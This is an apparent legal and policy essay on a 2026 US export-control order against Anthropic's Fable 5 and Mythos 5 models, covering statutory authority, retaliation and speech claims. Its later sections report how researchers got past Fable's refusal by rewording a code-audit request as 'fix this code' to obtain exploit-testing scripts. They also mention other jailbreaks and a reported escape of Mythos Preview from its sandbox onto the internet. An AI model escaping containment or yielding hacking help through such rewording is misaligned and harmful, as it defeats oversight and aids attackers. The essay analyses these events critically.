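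That analogy is good, but it applies only to people inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. A simpler objection, which applies wherever the user is, is that distillation takes a massive number of queries. The risk might justify controls on customers who query the model at that scale, or on laboratories in particular countries. It does not explain why answering a single question from a Canadian accountant would count as exporting Fable.

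Lutnick clearly meant the order to restrict access to the models. In his letter of 26 June, part of which Axios published, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to "export" Mythos 5 to the organisations on his list, which were getting permission to use the model, not copies of its weights. Read literally, though, the order might not have affected customers. It required a licence to export the models, so if using Fable online does not export it, Anthropic needed no licence to keep its service running. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that reading.

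### Do the cited provisions fit?

Even if access is an export, Lutnick still needed a rule requiring a licence for it. He cited two.

The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two groups of countries. Its list of intelligence bodies includes Russia's GRU and agencies in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with such a body or be used for military intelligence.

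Parts of the rule fit the order quite well. It applies to any item subject to the regulations, so it did not matter that the models were on no control list. The rule defines a military-intelligence "use" narrowly, as one that involves developing, operating or maintaining listed military items, and the Harvard essay objects that Lutnick never explained which such uses Fable enabled. But BIS can also rely on the risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence *user*, whatever that user wants it for. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a finding of that risk a factual basis.

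The difficulty is that Lutnick applied a rule about the spies of about a dozen countries to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". Commerce can defend some of that breadth. The rule covers intelligence officers "wherever located", they do not sign up under their own names, and blocking Russian IP addresses would not stop a GRU officer who rents a server in Lisbon. If Anthropic could not tell who its customers were, a control on only the listed countries would have been easy to evade.

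That argument does not work for people whose identity Anthropic knew. The company had vetted its own foreign employees and its Mythos partners, and nothing in the letter suggests that Lutnick considered them individually. Two weeks later he exempted many of these people, so he could evidently draw such distinctions. It is also a stretch to call all use of two models by all foreigners "specific exports".

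Anthropic could formally apply for a licence, but because the order relied on section 744.22, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows "interim controls", such as informing a company that it needs a licence, which sounds like the June directive. But those controls apply only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". As printed in the U.S. Code, subsection (a) requires a process in which several departments work together and consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. The process must also include a period for public notice and comment.

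Congress let Commerce control a technology without waiting after identifying it, but Commerce must still identify it first. This legal ground looks weak unless the department can point to an earlier finding that covers these models. When choosing the level of control, the Secretary must also consider which countries already face restrictions and who the likely users are. The order sets the same requirement for Britain and North Korea, so there is little sign that the Secretary considered these factors.

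The act also limits export controls more broadly. Officials should use them only after fully considering the effect on the American economy and "only to the extent necessary", and the system should be transparent and predictable. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. Congress leaned towards the first approach, since it warned that American controls work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. This gives Anthropic only limited support, because when the company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, its leading example was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is American.

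### Published software and emergency powers

The regulations do not cover published software or technology, but this exclusion seems unlikely to help Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines "published" as available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The Harvard essay calls the exclusion "a plausible out" for Anthropic because Fable was widely available, but the public could only use Fable, not obtain a copy to distribute. Mythos 5 was not open to the public at all.

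The exception fits open-weight models much better. BIS confirmed in 2016 that posting something on a public website takes it outside the regulations, apart from certain encryption software. BIS can therefore use an is-informed letter to restrict a developer that keeps its model behind safeguards, but probably not one that has already released its model for anyone to download.

The government might instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is the basis for most American sanctions and covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners than export law does. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, but has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard essay discusses the existing emergency order on information technology as a possible basis, but that order mainly targets foreign technology coming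 into the United States.

The emergency-powers act also contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using the act to block "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack this limit, but that appears to be mistaken. In section 4813(b) of the export-control act, Congress barred Commerce from controlling items that the emergency-powers act exempts, with an exception for certain presidential findings, and it repeated the bar for emerging technologies in section 4817. If Fable's answers are informational materials, the exemption therefore applies under either act.

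It is unclear whether the exemption covers Fable's answers. They are text, as books are, but the Treasury's version of the exemption protects materials that already exist, and Fable writes each answer only after someone asks. An Anthropic customer raised this issue in the Legion LegalTech lawsuit, filed on 23 June. The exemption overlaps with the constitutional protection of speech, but a court could apply it without deciding the constitutional question.

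### The bill that would have supplied the power

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. Its supporters were mainly concerned about chips. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent time on them over the internet. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) similarly reported that BIS did not consider providing cloud computing services to be an export.

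The bill would create a separate category, "remote access", for a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary finds that this use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It would also amend the sentence in the 2018 act that authorises is-informed letters, so that BIS could require a licence to "remotely access" an item as well as to export it. If that wording had been in force, Lutnick would have had a much stronger legal basis for applying his order to Anthropic's customers, including foreign nationals in the United States.

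The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The House had approved an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. On 25 June, nearly two weeks after the order, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the legislation.

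Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is useful but inconclusive evidence, because one chamber's view in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. Lawler's Democratic colleague Gabe Amo said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Still, McCormick said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced American chips remotely to train AI. Commerce would have to explain why remote use of a model is different from remote use of chips.

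### What Congress asked

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June raised most of these problems. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked him to identify every authority he relied on and the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use. They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could bypass that process. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. They requested answers by 26 June.

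Under the 2018 act, BIS must provide information it has obtained under its export powers if the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it. Other members of Congress can ask for it, but BIS does not have to provide it. The committee must generally keep confidential submissions secret, so the members best placed to learn why Lutnick acted may be unable to tell the public.

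At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's July hearing, Kessler defended the lack of an interagency review by distinguishing is-informed letters from licence applications, which other departments review, S&P Global reported. This defence is reasonable for the letter, because Congress told Commerce to consult other departments in setting up its system for sending such letters but did not clearly require their approval of each one. However, it does not apply to section 4817, under which the departments' joint work is part of identifying the technology.

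Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, since testing models before release is voluntary under the president's June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. In effect, companies that declined would risk export restrictions based on an untested reading of the law. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

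### How far courts can review the order

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on many new rules and lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. Section 4821 of the 2018 act exempts export controls from nearly all of that law, including its chapter on judicial review. So a company cannot use that chapter to argue in court that Lutnick gave no reasons, ignored the evidence or treated it worse than its competitors.

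Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that an official violated the constitution or acted outside any power that Congress granted. Courts hear the second kind of claim without the Administrative Procedure Act, but they usually require a plain violation of the statute, so a doubtful reading may survive. Departing from the 2014 cloud opinion does not by itself violate the statute, and government lawyers could rely on the broad language "transmission" of an item "in any manner". The missing identification under section 4817 is a clearer violation, but Commerce could drop that ground and defend the order under section 744.22 alone.

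Anthropic could also have disobeyed the order and defended itself afterwards, since Congress guarantees a formal hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty. But the statutory maximum fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also bar a company from exporting. With many foreign users, each of whom might count as a separate violation, no sensible company would choose to disobey.

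Lutnick did not concede any limit on his authority when he lifted the order. He still referred to the "export" and "deemed export" of the models in the statement Fox Business quoted, so Commerce could rely on the same theory again.

### Which parts of the order stand up

| What Commerce claimed power over | Authority | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notifying one company privately that it needs an export licence | Firm | Congress expressly allowed it |
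| Sending the weights to military intelligence in the listed countries | Firm | An item leaves the country for a recipient the rule covers |
| Showing the weights to foreign staff in the United States | Arguable | Probably a release of technology, though weights resemble object code |
| Answers that help someone build controlled hacking tools | Arguable | The answers may be technology, but Lutnick did not specify any |
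| Extending the licence requirement beyond the listed countries | Arguable for anonymous users, weak for people Anthropic had vetted | Spies can hide among ordinary customers, but not easily among known employees |
| Ordinary use of the models by foreigners, at home or abroad | Weak | Users receive no part of the model, and BIS had said that using cloud software exports nothing |
| Interim control of an emerging technology | Weak | Commerce has shown no sign of completing the required identification |

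A developer's warning does not by itself trigger any of these provisions. Section 744.22 requires officials to find an unacceptable risk involving military intelligence, and section 4817 requires the government to identify a technology as essential to national security. A warning can be evidence for either finding. Congress listed "publicly available information" among the sources for identifying emerging technologies, so officials could properly consider Anthropic's system card alongside classified reports. But a system card mostly describes what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. To use section 744.22, Commerce also needs evidence about who is likely to obtain the model, and a developer's warning may contain very little of that.

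## Can a ban unlawfully punish a developer for its speech?

Officials may treat a developer's warning as evidence for an export control, but the First Amendment forbids them to impose the control as punishment for the warning. A company can sue over such punishment even though Congress shielded export controls from most other court challenges. Punishing a warning is hard to distinguish from using it as evidence, since an official who reads a system card and then stops the model has acted partly because the developer spoke, whatever his motive.

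### Evidence or punishment

In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. Todd Mitchell had urged a group to attack a white boy, and Wisconsin lengthened his sentence because he had chosen the victim by race. The Court rejected Mitchell's argument that the state was punishing his beliefs.

*Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004) later applied the same idea to a product. The sellers of a herbal extract wanted to claim on the label that it relieved the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. That claim would have made the extract an unapproved drug, because American law treats a product as a drug if its seller intends it to treat disease. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the regulator use the label as evidence of that intent. So a regulator can sometimes stop a sale because of what the seller says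 about the product. But Congress had made the seller's intent decisive for drugs, and the export rules Lutnick cited do not give a developer's description of its model that role.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns, and had offered them leniency on unrelated violations if they did. It made no difference that some of the insurance policies broke New York law. A threat can count as coercion even without a formal order.

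Officials often have more than one motive, and *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) sets the test for such cases. An Ohio school board gave two reasons for not rehiring a teacher, Fred Doyle: he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and he had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court ruled that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech, not just that it lawfully could have.

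Suppose the Commerce Department bans a model and cites the developer's warning that the model can break into every major operating system. The warning is protected speech and the ban harms the developer, so the case depends on causation. The warning certainly influenced the decision, but if that alone proved retaliation, officials could never use speech as evidence. It is more useful to ask whether they would have issued the same order if the developer had kept quiet and they had learned the same facts from CAISI's tests. If so, they acted on the danger, and if not, they punished the developer for its warning.

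If a rival escapes a ban only because officials have no evidence about its model, that is unfair to the more candid company, but it is not retaliation.

A developer's opinions are also worse evidence than its test results. When David Sacks defended the June directive, he mentioned that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation. Officials may weigh Anthropic's claim about the model, but its request for regulation is a political position and isn't evidence of whether Fable's safeguards work.

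### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Before Anthropic released Fable, it had accused the administration of retaliation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that came to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

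On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", then gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

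Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). He relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
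| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation and both public directives | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliatory | 25 September: lawful by two votes to one, and not retaliatory |
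| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Defense Department's written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

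The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which holds that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring subversion or deceit, and thought that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. Her worry seems justified, because safety training also makes a model refuse certain requests, so the majority's reading could cover ordinary safeguards as well as contract terms.

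The two courts also disagreed about motive. Both accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which Katsas found no link between that advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause.

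Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and the threat came only after the disagreement reached the press. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

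Amodei refused the contract clause and criticised the government in the same public statement, so timing alone cannot show which one the government was responding to. Katsas is more convincing on what started the dispute, since Hegseth had tied his threat to the clause two days before that statement. The breadth of the response supports Lin, because a fear of sabotaged military systems does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Defense Department's supply chain, where the contract explanation fits best. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the different measures before each court, though both formal designations rested on Michael's memo.

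The courts also divided the burden of proof differently. Once Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, she required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Katsas found no causal connection between the speech and the government's action, so the government had nothing to rebut.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, objecting in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured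 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Was the June directive retaliation?

The Pentagon case makes retaliation in June more plausible but does not prove it. Lin found that, less than four months before the directive, the President and a cabinet secretary had punished Anthropic for criticising them. But Lutnick runs a different department, used a different law and gave a different reason. A court would need evidence that he shared the earlier motive or acted for someone who did. Even in the Pentagon case, where officials had published their insults alongside their orders, two of the three appeals judges saw no retaliation.

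Relations had also improved in between. On 17 April, Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos, and the press reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. An administration determined to destroy Anthropic would be unlikely to have done this. But the Defense Department reaffirmed its designation in the first week of June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Amodei's essay calling for mandatory testing appeared about a week later, two days before the directive.

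The officials' remarks in June are suspicious because they concerned Anthropic's manner more than its model. One source spoke of an "attitude fix", and a senior official spoke of a loss of trust. The government's last argument before Lin was also about trust, and Lin rejected it because the distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism. In June, though, the officials complained about how the company had handled a reported security flaw. A regulator may reasonably care whether a company takes a flaw seriously, so the loss of trust they described is weaker evidence of retaliation.

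The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, argued that the treatment was unequal because other models had similar hacking abilities but faced only a voluntary testing scheme. This would be strong evidence that the ban was punishment if officials had known that a rival's model was as capable and as easy to jailbreak. One official had said that no rival passed the bar set by Mythos, but outsiders cannot tell whether this was true or an excuse without the government's test results.

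The order fits its stated purpose poorly, which also supports Anthropic's case. But haste could explain the poor fit, and officials had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal.

The best evidence against retaliation is that the order resulted from a report by Amazon, which profits from Anthropic's success and so had little reason to invent a problem. Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, which is consistent with a temporary security measure but doesn't rule out a short punishment that ended in concessions.

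The government's later request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about more than one developer. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported the request as part of an aggressive approach to both companies. The request is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks, because OpenAI agreed and nobody knows whether it would have received an order if it had refused. Tillipman points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that every other frontier developer had by then seen the consequences of defying the government.

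On the public evidence, a retaliation claim over the June directive would probably fail. Lin distinguished the Pentagon's measures from an executive order on federal unions that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had upheld earlier in 2026. That order contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate security basis, so hostile remarks in an accompanying document were not enough to support a retaliation claim. Lutnick's letter looks more like the union order than like Hegseth's post. Internal emails could change this assessment, as Michael's memo did for Lin.

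### Is a model itself speech?

A ban might violate the First Amendment even if nobody meant to punish the developer for its warning, because the model and the text it produces might themselves be protected speech. If they are, requiring a licence before anyone may use them could be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

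EFF relies on a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish it. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no adequate court review. A company that receives an is-informed letter could make much the same complaints.

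*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the full court never ruled. Other appeals courts have since protected source code, but one of them held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that the government can regulate what code does if it meets a less demanding standard. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, and model weights resemble object code more than source code.

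A model's answers look much more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Anthropic could argue that it shapes the answers through training, much as an editor shapes a magazine. Users could argue that they use the model to write, or that they have a right to receive information. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

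The June directive complicates the users' claim. Foreign nationals living in the United States can invoke the First Amendment, but foreigners abroad generally cannot. Americans have the strongest right to receive information, but Lutnick's order did not formally apply to them, so they would have to persuade a court to consider the order's practical effect.

Even protected text can be dangerous, as the government argued in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

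A government lawyer defending an AI ban would cite *Progressive* for the principle that a grave enough danger can justify a prior restraint, but the facts of the case are less helpful to the government. There, the government had a statute that specifically restricted nuclear weapons data and allowed injunctions, and it had to persuade a judge about one particular article. Lutnick stopped two general-purpose models by letter, which also blocked all the harmless text they would have written. The end of the case also shows that a restraint achieves little once the same information is available elsewhere.

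The government would be more likely to win if it persuaded a court to treat the ban as a regulation of a hacking tool that only incidentally affects speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would shut the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, but applied a less demanding test because Congress's concern about Chinese access to users' data had nothing to do with what people posted. Concern about foreign spies obtaining Fable is similarly unrelated to the content of its answers. But if the government fears that someone will learn from Fable how to attack a network, the danger comes from that content, and a court might apply the strictest test.

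## How strong is a developer's warning as evidence of danger?

A developer's warning is strong evidence only if developers warn about dangerous models much more often than about harmless ones. Nobody has good figures for either rate, so officials have to judge each warning by what the developer knew, what it stood to gain and which form of the model it described.

### Knowledge and interest

The developer usually knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff trained the model and can run it without safeguards, while most outsiders see only the finished product.

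A developer that warns about its own model also seems to be speaking against its own interest. A company that says its product could help criminals break into networks invites lawsuits and regulation and worries its customers. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. When the speaker cannot testify, the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A court wouldn't need this exception to use Anthropic's words against Anthropic, because a party's own statements are admissible against it anyway, but the reasoning behind the exception also applies to a developer's warning.

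In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest. Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted knowing about it but said he was carrying it for someone else. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker, since people often mix damaging truths with convenient falsehoods. Developers also make both damaging and self-serving claims. The reasoning behind the exception lends credibility to Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is very good at hacking, which could hurt the company, but not to its claim that safeguards make Fable safe, which helps it sell Fable.

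A warning about hacking ability may not hurt the AI company that issues it, because it can advertise the model and support calls for testing rules that a rich developer can afford more easily than a small rival. A warning is more convincing when the developer gives something up, as Anthropic did in April when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, but in June Anthropic warned about the same kind of ability while launching a product. Admissions of failure are also more convincing than claims about a model's power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos Preview had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and connected to the internet.

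Outside tests support Anthropic's April warning about what Mythos Preview could do, but OpenAI soon had a comparable model. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. The model completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. CFR cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a comparable model, but on the institute's hardest individual hacking tasks, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder.

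### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 of 2,000 new models (5%) are seriously dangerous. Developers warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones, or 90 dangerous models and 570 harmless ones. An official who knows only that a developer has warned about a model should put the chance that it is dangerous at 90 in 660, or about 14%. The warning nearly triples the official's estimate from 5%, but roughly six out of seven warnings are false alarms.

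Now suppose developers warn about only 5% of harmless models. They still warn about 90 dangerous models, but only 95 harmless ones, so a warning raises the chance of danger to 90 in 185, or about 49%. A warning is stronger evidence here because developers give fewer of them about harmless models, even though they are no better at spotting dangerous ones.

Developers probably issue many warnings because they cannot rule out a danger. In 2025, for example, companies sensibly added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But a company that warns in every such case will warn about many harmless models.

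Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. The warning's ratio is 3 in the first case (90% divided by 30%) and 18 in the second. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose the official in the first case then orders an independent test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A dangerous model is therefore 16 times as likely to fail as a harmless one. If the model fails, the odds that it is dangerous rise from 90:570 to about 2.5:1, and the probability rises from 14% to about 72%. In this example, one good test is much stronger evidence than the warning.

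The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of new models were dangerous, the warning alone would raise the chance to about 43%. The test also has to add new information. If a developer warned because its model had failed a test, an agency that repeats the same test mostly learns that the developer was honest, and should not multiply the odds by 16 again.

### Sacks's argument and Anthropic's reply

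David Sacks's defence of the June directive is the clearest attempt to use a developer's own words as evidence against the developer. Sacks said Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon. If it was one, and someone had got through the barrier between it and Fable's users, the public could now reach it. His argument relies on Anthropic's account of what the model can do, which Anthropic is well placed to know, but not on its reassurances about the barrier.

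Anthropic replied that Fable had safeguards and that the gap in them was small. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that its own teams, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it said hurt its relations with customers. Anthropic concluded that Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already on sale.

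The argument therefore depends on whether the gap gave Fable's users Mythos's special abilities or only abilities that other models already offered. Sacks did not make this distinction when he asked Anthropic to fix any gap, "big or small".

He also set a standard that no developer can meet. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Vassilev's institute is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive. If every model has some gap in its guardrails, finding one in Fable is very weak evidence that Fable is unusually dangerous.

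Sacks could have found better support in Anthropic's own documents. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a disclosure in Fable's system card. Within hours, the UK institute had built a jailbreak that worked for single exchanges, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak, but it had little to gain by publishing the finding, so the disclosure deserves more weight than the company's general praise for its safeguards. The case for singling out Fable is weaker, though, because in April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the government did not take that model off the market.

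### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. They first told three Anthropic models, including Fable 5, to check all the code for security problems, and Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". They used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

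The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* describes the same work in more alarming terms. It reports that the prompts got past Fable's guardrails to the underlying Mythos model, and that someone could turn the scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a script that tests a fix often has to try the attack the fix should stop.

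Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Fable had demonstrated an attack in only one case, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If even models that nobody proposes to ban produce the same result, that result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change an official's estimate of how dangerous Fable is.

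Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the retests it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers used known flaws and planted ones, and Anthropic described the flaws it saw demonstrated as relatively simple. Weaker models could match Fable on easy flaws even if the same prompt would unlock much more on harder code. A more revealing test would be to give Fable code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, ask it to fix the code, and check whether the repair reveals the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an attack from a security patch, and it tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. The government could reasonably have worried about the harder cases, and a test like this would have shown whether that worry was justified.

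CAISI's high opinion of the safeguards is known only through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in announcing it. But Anthropic did so on the day Commerce lifted the order, when the department could easily have contradicted it, so the claim is probably close to the truth. It is vague, however, and gives no attack success rate. Resilient Cyber adds that CAISI verified Anthropic's figure of over 99% for blocking Amazon's technique, but Anthropic did not claim that CAISI had verified it. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, cites people close to the matter as saying that the agencies that tested and approved Fable before launch were within Commerce itself.

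Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She argued that defenders need this kind of help and that trying to remove it would only weaken the model for defence. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked her to review the paper, so she was not wholly independent, though she has also held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. Techzine reported her as saying that no jailbreak had occurred, whereas Fortune described her as finding the jailbreak easy. The two accounts differ mostly in how they use the word "jailbreak". Fable refused under one wording and then helped under another, which fits the usual meaning of a minor jailbreak.

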